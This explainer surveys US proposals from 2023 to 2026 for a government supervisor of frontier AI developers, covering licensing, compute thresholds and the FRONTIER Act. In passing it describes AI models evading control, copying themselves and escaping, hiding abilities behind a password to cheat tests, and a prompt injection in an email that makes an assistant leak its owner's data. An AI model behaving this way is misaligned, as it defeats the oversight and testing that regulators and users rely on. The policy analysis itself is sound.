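# Proposals for a Standing Government Supervisor of Frontier AI Developers

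## What a standing AI supervisor would be, and why it was proposed

A standing AI supervisor is a proposed government body that would continuously oversee the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence models. It could ask those companies for information, inspect their work and give them orders without waiting for an accident or a complaint. The United States has no such body. Since 2023, senators, representatives, state legislators, academics and AI companies have drawn up plans for one. The plans differ considerably in the powers they would give it. As of December 2026, every federal plan is still a bill, a draft or a framework.

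The supervisor would oversee frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They are a type of foundation model, which is trained on a very large body of text, code or images and can then be used for many tasks, such as writing letters, debugging software or answering questions about chemistry. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Nobody can measure how capable a model is before it exists, so many bills use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training as a proxy. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*.

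### Supervision and the alternatives to it

Banks are already supervised this way. An examiner can visit a healthy bank, read its loan files and tell the managers to change how they lend, even if no depositor has lost money. Most law works differently. A lawsuit begins with someone who has suffered harm and can show who caused it, and the court then decides who pays. One-off enforcement begins with a suspicion about a particular practice. An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission opens a case, wins or settles it, and moves on. Rules on uses govern what a hospital or an employer may do with AI, whichever model the software runs on. An employer might have to test hiring software for bias, for instance. A country can have a supervisor alongside all of these, but without one it has no official who knows what a developer is training in a given month.

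The word "supervision" covers several different powers. A license is permission that a regulator may refuse or revoke, and without it the activity is illegal. Drug approval works this way, since a manufacturer cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees. Registration is weaker because the firm must file information, but the regulator cannot refuse a complete filing. A state office, for example, accepts a company's annual report without judging the business. Pre-release review is an examination of a model, by the government or on its behalf, before the developer offers it to others. A deployment hold is a government order that stops or delays a model's release. Similarly, a building inspector examines a new building before tenants move in and may order it to stay closed until an electrician fixes bad wiring. A law may let officials test a model without giving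 them the power to keep it off the market.

### The argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made the fullest early argument for regulating the developers of AI and not only its users. Its two dozen authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They were concerned with foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The rules they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. The models then on the market did not yet appear to them to pose risks that severe, and their argument was about the next generation.

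A developer cannot tell in advance everything a new model will be able to do. Overall error falls fairly smoothly as computing power, data and model size grow, but particular skills have sometimes arrived abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but abilities would be hard to predict even without them, because the range of possible tasks is too large to test exhaustively. A model can also gain abilities after its release, when customers train it further on their own data, connect it to a search engine or find a better way to prompt it. For example, users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. Anderljung and colleagues also mention that a user found a string, "solidgoldmagikarp", that made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction, years after the model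 came out.

Even when a developer knows that a model has a dangerous ability, it is hard to keep people from using it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests partly works, but users have found phrasings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads and follows, sending its owner's data to a stranger. Developers also cannot sort good uses from bad by looking at what the model produces. The same persuasive paragraph may be ordinary office writing or propaganda, depending on who sends it to whom, which the developer cannot see during training.

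Another concern is that models can be copied. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so far more people could misuse a model than could build it. The paper gives examples of models being copied or reproduced. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 on many benchmarks about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. An open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about two years. The authors grant that these cases may not be typical and that some of the copying may have been harmless or useful. They add that a thief can take a model before its developer releases it to anyone.

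The three difficulties are worst in combination. A company might release a model without knowing that it can help with some kind of weapon, and by the time a user finds out, there are copies on machines that no court order can reach. The paper therefore concludes that regulation has to reach the developer during training, at release and afterwards. For the same reason, it argues that rules for particular sectors will leave a gap, because a regulator can't find a criminal who exploits a hidden ability as easily as it can find a hospital or a power company.

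The argument for continuous oversight is strongest when developers can neither predict a model's abilities well nor recall it after release, as with a model whose weights anyone can download. If they could predict its abilities well, one thorough test before sale might be enough, as it is for a household appliance. If they could recall it, fines and lawsuits after harm occurred would be more useful. The argument is weaker for a model kept on a company's own servers, where the company can monitor use and shut the model off, provided nobody steals it.

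Anderljung and colleagues derive three building blocks from the three problems. The first is safety standards, written and revised with AI researchers, safety and ethics specialists and consumer representatives. In 2023 such standards barely existed for frontier models, and there was no full set of tests for dangerous abilities. The second is visibility. Regulators need to know what developers are doing, whether through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits or legal protection for whistleblowers. The third is compliance, for which the paper describes increasingly severe measures. Companies might certify themselves, though Anderljung and colleagues expect this to be insufficient. A supervisory authority might investigate violators, name them publicly, fine them and, in egregious cases, bar them from the market. Or the government might require a license to release a frontier model,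 and perhaps to develop one.

They would reserve licenses for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they warned that early rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology. They left open which agency, new or existing, should do the work. The paper supports an authority that can get information from companies and penalize them, but it treats a licensing agency as something governments may come to need.

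### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

The best-known public discussion of a licensing agency took place two months before the white paper appeared, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. There were three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Much of the questioning reflected regret over social media, an industry that several senators thought Congress had shielded from lawsuits and then failed to regulate. Richard Durbin, Democrat of Illinois, could not recall large companies ever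 coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. This left open how much power a regulator would have, since it can refuse a license but not a complete registration. Altman was more specific when John Kennedy, Republican of Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, also contains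 his exchange with Lindsey Graham, Republican of South Carolina, who compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a reactor. Graham wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by revoking its license, and Altman agreed.

He told Mazie Hirono, Democrat of Hawaii, that licensing was meant for the much more powerful systems he expected later, not for systems with the capabilities of 2023 models. In his view, smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects should remain free to work below the licensing threshold. He thought the amount of computing power would be the easiest way to set the threshold, though he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities.

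Marcus wanted more than that, and he did not limit his proposals to future systems. He called for a safety review before wide deployment, like the FDA's, in which a developer would have to convince qualified outside reviewers that the benefits outweigh the harms. He also wanted a monitoring agency that could recall products already in use, and public money for safety research. He told Durbin that existing agencies could each respond in some ways, but that a Cabinet-level organization was probably needed because of the number of risks and the amount of information to keep up with.

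Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM favored what it called precision regulation, which would set rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and would not regulate the technology itself. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered "I don't think so" and pointed to existing regulators, although she allowed that some tools might need a license. She later explained that she did not want to slow action on risks that were already real. Christopher Coons, Democrat of Delaware, replied that the existing regulators lack money and many of the legal powers they need, and she accepted the point.

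Hirono raised a different problem with IBM's position. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she doubted that a regulator could tell those apart by looking at uses. IBM and the white paper disagreed on a similar point. Regulating uses works well when the dangerous uses are known and the users are easy to find, but Anderljung and colleagues expected that neither condition would reliably hold for frontier models.

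The law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Cory Booker and Peter Welch among the senators who supported a federal AI agency. Tech Policy Press reported that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he and other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) also noted the change from his earlier support. His 2023 testimony is good evidence that the head of a leading developer once thought a licensing agency acceptable, but it is not a reliable guide to what the companies would accept now.

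### The main proposals, 2023 to 2026

Congress has enacted none of the proposals below, all of which would supervise frontier development rather than forbid it. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe updated in August, shows only one enacted AI statute, which concerns nonconsensual sexual images. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

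The FRONTIER Act, the newest of the bills, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Samp, Tobey and colleagues outline in *US Federal*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, and BillTrack50, another tracking service, summarizes its emergency powers. An older Senate bill regained attention in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about the companies' products. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that its sponsors, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, pressed for a vote. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda of the next Congress, in which Democrats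 will hold both chambers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements. The table uses its name from before the administration renamed it.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsor | Body | Strongest power | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Licensing agency | Sam Altman, OpenAI | New federal agency | Grant and revoke licenses | Testimony only |
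| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Anderljung and colleagues | Supervisory authority, new or existing | License to release, perhaps to develop | White paper |
| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | Independent oversight body | License | Framework only |
| February 2024 | California SB 1047 | State Senator Scott Wiener | Frontier Model Division, in early versions | Lawsuits by the state attorney general | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
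| April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks | Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King | New or existing federal body | License before release | Framework; led to S. 5616 |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Senator Romney and others | Review office in the Commerce Department | Review before release | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy | No release outside the testing program | Pending; sponsors seek a vote |
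| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | CAISI, with licensed private evaluators | Compulsory outside audits | Discussion draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Representatives Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Commerce Department, with licensed private evaluators | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Pending in House committees |

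## Which developers and models would be supervised

People in industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, as Bullock and colleagues noted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024). They have not agreed on where the category begins. Legislators can define it by the type of model, the computing power used to train it, the size of the company, or the capabilities the model shows in testing. The choice matters because a developer outside the definition has no obligations to the supervisor.

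### Naming, counting and testing

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, would have covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. Defining coverage by example is enough for a statement of principles, but a company has to know before it starts training whether it needs a license, and it can't determine that from a comparison to GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that welcomed the plan, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that the eventual bill would need specific criteria.

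The facial recognition clause applies based on how a system is used, and such triggers can reach very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs or services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

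Most later bills count training compute instead. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the advantages. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Regulators can define and check the amount of compute fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers because the biggest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. CSET nevertheless cautions against relying on compute alone.

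Romney's 2024 U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, covers a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations only if it is also accessible to users in the United States and is either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cybersecurity.

A capability trigger would target dangerous abilities directly, which is why Altman preferred one in 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would work yet. Researchers still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and those properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The trigger would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. S. 5616 gave capability a smaller role. At least every two years, the Commerce Department would recommend to Congress any changes to the definition,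 based on what models could do in areas such as biological and cyber risk.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by compute and company size, though its lowest tier depends on compute alone. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modifications. Any entity that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer.

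A "large" frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had gross revenue above $50 million and incurred at least $1 billion in AI-related development expenditures over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" frontier developer, the thresholds are revenue above $5 billion and expenditures of at least $10 billion over the same period. Expenditures include training, security and evaluation, however the company's accountants classify them. A company's tier can change on the first day of any month.

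Each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it, from public reports at the bottom to a licensed private evaluator at the top. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

Here is how three invented firms would fare, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

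| Firm | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aster, a research lab that lives on investors' money | $20 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Birch, an online retailer with an AI division | $90 billion | $4 billion | Large |
| Cobalt, a chatbot company | $14 billion | $30 billion | Very large |

Cobalt meets both requirements for the top tier, which are based on revenue and AI spending. Birch has far more revenue than Cobalt but doesn't spend enough on AI to qualify. Aster spends three times the required amount but does not qualify because it sells almost nothing, even though its model could be as capable as Cobalt's.

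Revenue measures sales, but a lab can build something dangerous before it sells anything. A revenue test protects young companies from paperwork, but the spending test already does that, since a company that can spend $3 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Without the revenue tests, Aster would move up to the large tier and the other two firms would stay where they are.

The gap was wider in the June 2026 discussion draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with state laws and found that the draft covered even ordinary frontier developers only if they had more than $50 million in revenue, which would have excluded Aster entirely. The state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers, and the FRONTIER Act now likewise has no revenue test for its bottom tier.

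### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

In 2024, California legislators put a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters mostly meant it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No one has found that models become dangerous at that level, and the threshold stays fixed as the technology changes.

One change is in algorithmic efficiency, as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. In three years it would take 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold, and a company could build the model without becoming a frontier developer. The Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), list efficiency and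 distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, including models that are no longer near the frontier. California's legislators tried to deal with this by adding a second condition to SB 1047, that the training compute cost at least $100 million.

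The sources of a model's abilities have also changed. Developers once spent about 99 percent of training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the share for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, at 10 to 20 percent. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, also improved when it had more computing time to work on a question, which no training threshold measures. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 line but could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Caputo (2025) argues more broadly that regulators could roughly predict a model's capability from its inputs as long as progress came from larger pretraining runs, and that this period seemed to be ending. The prediction gets worse once a good part of the progress comes from elsewhere,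 even if pretraining still matters.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but adding up the operations is still not simple. The Act doesn't specify whether to count the computing used when one model generates training data for another, or how to treat a failed run that the developer restarts or a model that continues to learn after release. It is also unclear whether a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model must count the original training, which could cause a modest project to be classified as a frontier model. Companies near the threshold will have a reason to choose whichever interpretation keeps them below it, and officials may have to audit their calculations.

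Distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs, avoids the threshold more directly because the new model picks up some of the older one's skill without repeating its training. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale (Truth on the Market, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). It is less certain how much distillation adds to the danger, and *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask this before they restrict models. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in its provision on emergency orders. An order against a model also applies, by default, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The Act's definition of a frontier model has no such clause, so a distilled model that took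 fewer than 10^26 operations would ordinarily be outside the Act.

### Thresholds that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the aim as reaching the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

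That aim will sometimes require a lower threshold. The Act requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute figure. If developers learned to build a model that could help make a biological weapon with 4 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not expand the definition to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the Act. If cheap chips instead led developers to train harmless models with more than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could exempt those models, and the change could take effect as soon as 180 days after the final rule. Officials could not fix Aster's case either, because that would require lowering or removing the revenue figure.

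The restriction keeps an agency from extending its own authority to companies that Congress never meant to regulate, and smaller developers can rely on it when they plan. But it could also leave a dangerous model without a supervisor, which is a more serious mistake than making a company file some unnecessary reports. Congress could keep most of the protection against agency overreach if it also allowed reductions but required its own approval for them.

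### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by basing coverage on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no compute or revenue test, and they offer the dollar figure only as an illustration. Aster would qualify if, for example, it had spent $1.6 billion of its $3 billion on such work last year.

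Their main argument is that many of the dangers do not come from any single model, so a rule about the properties of each model would miss them. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that the developer guarded badly. An employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep models safe. Or a company might own a very capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

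Some proposals compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A pill doesn't usually become riskier because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but mismanagement at a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. For this reason, American law often regulates financial firms themselves. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on the developer's continuing work against new attacks.

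Defining coverage by company also makes the law easier to write. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that applies to each "new" model has to define when a changed model counts as new. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to write criteria for this. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or offers, and report big decisions in between. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly suggests that applying the same requirements to each of several near-identical models may be redundant, so policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models.

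A company could try to avoid supervision by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, in banking and labor law for example, and that the split would be easy to notice with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act adds up the figures for a developer and its affiliates, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary," so a lawyer could argue that a subsidiary the developer owns directly doesn't count.

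The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risk. Spending has some of the same weaknesses as compute here, since better algorithms reduce both and a firm that cheaply distills a rival's model would fall below either threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the biggest developers would still need watching, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first, and that the government has few experts to spare. This argument is convincing for a supervisor meant to understand the frontier, but less so for one meant to keep weapons expertise from spreading.

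They also consider mixed designs, in which a model brings a company under the law and the duties then extend to the whole company, and call this a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since its private evaluators would examine a very large developer's governance as well as its models. But coverage still depends on compute, so a company that spent $12 billion on AI and kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer. Even at a covered company, the required safety framework needs to cover only frontier models, which could leave out a small, capable one like o1-mini. A law that covered developers above either a compute or a spending threshold, and extended their duties to all their advanced models, would close both gaps.

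### Models used only inside the developer

A developer can use a model before anyone outside the company has access to it. It might use the model to trade on financial markets, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the risk of doing so depends on the company's other systems as well as the model. A model with goals its developer did not intend might also help build its successors or monitor the company's security.

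The FRONTIER Act clearly covers models that developers are training or using internally. Its emergency orders can suspend either activity at any frontier developer. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks, normally every three months. The evaluators of very large developers would have to cover internal use too. According to FPF, the June draft also provided for reports on internal use.

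The Senate proposals cover unreleased models less completely. The 2023 framework applied to companies "developing" advanced models, which seems to include unreleased ones. S. 5616 covered only models accessible to users in the United States, so a model that only the developer's staff could use would count only if they were "users." Its review came before deployment, which it defined as giving access outside the developer's custody. The central prohibition in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill also concerns release.

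In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment means keeping a model within the systems where its developer intends it to operate, which matters before release as well as after.

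Aster's model would still be hard for the government to detect. Aster would not have to publish a report on the model if it never let outsiders use it, because that duty begins with deployment. It would not have to register either, because only large developers do. The Secretary of Commerce could order Aster to stop using the model, but might not know that the model existed until Aster or someone else reported an incident.

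## Licenses to train or release a model

A licensing law might require Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, to get a regulator's approval before it trained or released a new model. If officials instead reviewed releases and blocked them only by exception, Cobalt could go ahead unless they acted.

Licensing usually begins with an application that describes the model and the company's precautions. The regulator checks the application against conditions that it or Congress has set, then grants the license, refuses it or grants it with limits, for instance on who may use the model. It then monitors whether the company follows the terms. Some licenses expire and the company has to apply for renewal, while others last until the regulator suspends or revokes them. Revoking a license does little about copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

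The time an agency has to review an application also matters. Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe* that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that Congress lengthened this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A short deadline protects applicants from delay, but if a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency ends up licensing products it hasn't examined.

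### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The one-page framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023 addresses only part of this sequence. The developers it covers would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and adverse incident reporting.

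The four conditions cover a company's practices, and the framework doesn't specify any test result that would rule out a license. Cobalt could have an excellent testing program, discover that its model helps people make biological weapons, and still meet all four.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses." Read literally, this would cover applicants but not current license holders. The body would also maintain a public database of models and incidents, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the body.

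The framework has no criteria for granting a license, no deadline for the decision and no appeals procedure. It also leaves open whether a license covers a company or a single model, how long it lasts and what would justify revoking it. Such gaps are normal in a page of principles, but how they were filled would largely determine how strict the system was. The Center for AI Policy suggested some answers in October 2023. It wanted the licensing body to look at a model's technical safeguards, the developer's information security, and tests for abilities such as writing malware, deceiving people strategically and copying itself. It also proposed a fast-track exemption for systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detectors.

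CSET pointed out that the government would first need to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm, and offered its work on a database of AI incidents as a starting point. Such a database is more useful for harms that have already happened than for those that most worried Anderljung and colleagues, which nobody had yet observed.

### A license to deploy or a license to develop

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two stages at which a government could require a license. A deployment license would allow a developer to release a model widely. To get and keep the license, the developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. Drug approval is the closest parallel. A development license would come earlier. To get one, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

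They think a deployment license might not be enough, partly because a model could be stolen before release. Another reason is that developers let paid testers and their own staff use a model well before the public can, so it may be unclear when deployment begins. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to develop intellectual property that it sells in some other form. A development license would also let regulators see earlier what companies were building.

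Development licenses have precedents in American law. Testing an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo a security assessment and admit inspectors. But unlike a laboratory that orders anthrax, a developer starting a training run does not know what it will get. There is no finished model to test, so a development license has to depend on the company's security and its predictions about the model.

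The paper would reserve licenses for the highest-risk activities, partly because a license requirement burdens every applicant, including those whose models would have been harmless, while a fine falls only on a company that has broken the rules. Anderljung and colleagues also feared that badly designed rules would slow research on making AI reliable and safe, and so worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve. No full set of tests for dangerous abilities existed in 2023, and without one a regulator would have the power to refuse a license but often no good grounds for doing so.

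They do sketch how a risk assessment could lead to a decision. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. A model with severe risks only in some uses could be released with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. Their example is an assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

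The hardest cases are models for which testers find no severe risk but remain quite uncertain. The paper proposes allowing their release with careful monitoring and limits on giving the weights to high-risk parties, and possibly lifting these restrictions after a period such as 12 months. This gives the developer much of the benefit of the doubt, which is riskier when anyone can download the model.

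### The approval gates of *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* puts more of that burden on the developer. Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, based the plan mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. His hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a company planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. The company would have to stop at each gate until the agency let it continue.

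| Stage | What the developer provides | What it needs to proceed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The amount of compute it intends to use | A report of that amount, which exempts smaller projects |
| Before training | Model design and data, schedule, predicted abilities, safety measures, secure sites | Training authorization |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions of the model, and a plan for final experiments | An agreed list of safety requirements, the experiment plan and the finished model |
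| Before release | Evidence and arguments that the model meets each requirement | A deployment card that sets out the permitted uses, with instructions for continued safety |
| After release | Further tests, incident reports and access for inspectors | No further gate, but the agency may fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate |

The plan's most original feature is the set of predictions a company makes before training. Cobalt might predict that a third of the way through training, its model would correctly answer 40 to 50 percent of the questions on a biology test. If the model scored 70 percent, Cobalt would have to revise its later predictions, and the agency could require better security. An oversight board could pause training in an extreme case, such as when a model already matched the best in the world and was still expected to improve substantially. A company would pay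 for unnecessary precautions if it overestimated its model and risk a pause if it underestimated it. This gives companies a reason to understand their models, though they may not be able to.

While training continues, the agency would write the list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet them. Aviation rules show how specific such a list can be. A two-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the takeoff surface, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, including 32 for the Airbus A380. For AI, Salvador suggests requirements such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of bias, but he does not offer a list as detailed as aviation's.

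After training, the developer would run the experiments. The agency would repeat a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones, and would have full access to the model. If it could not confirm that the model met a requirement, the developer could supply more evidence, change the model or ask for permission to deploy it more narrowly. Each approval would apply to one model in one setting. For instance, a model used only by trusted employees might face fewer requirements about bias.

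Salvador sees no need for regular license renewal, because AI moves so quickly. He would have the agency and the company repeat the tests periodically after release, using the best techniques available. Forgoing renewal is sensible only if these tests take place, since new prompting methods and software tools can give an old model new abilities. Salvador would also require the company to notify the agency before fine-tuning a model to fix a weakness, although the model would usually stay in use meanwhile.

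The plan comes with an unusually frank assessment of its own feasibility. Salvador rates five problems as "deep," meaning that approval could not work without much more research or preparation:

- A company might secretly use or release a model that the agency had not approved.
- Officials might be unable to write a complete list of safety requirements.
- Developers might be unable to prove that a model meets them.
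- The compute threshold would become outdated.
- Delays might cost the United States its lead.

Cheating on tests is a realistic worry. Volkswagen equipped 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have also shown that a developer could train a model to show its abilities only when the user enters a password.

Delay would also be harmful. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but even an 11-month review could use up most of an AI developer's lead, which Salvador believes never lasts longer than a year. His process would save time by having the final tests planned during training, which generally takes several months.

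Salvador concludes that none of these five problems seems insurmountable, which is more optimistic than his own ratings justify. Two of them concern whether anyone can establish that a model is safe, which is the purpose of the certificate, and he thinks the list of requirements is unlikely to succeed without significant investment in better methods. The plan persuasively describes what a licensing agency would do each month, but it doesn't show that the agency could yet make good decisions.

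### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (April 2024) turned the idea into a draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*.

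The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers of concern. At first, developers would have no duties for systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Medium-concern systems are those above that threshold, and their developers would have to register their training plans and test the systems every month. If a system scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, its developer would have to stop training and report the result. High-concern systems, which are at or near the frontier or have a capability that could pose major security risks, would need permits. The agency would have 12 months to define a more dangerous tier and 30 months to set requirements for deploying systems in it.

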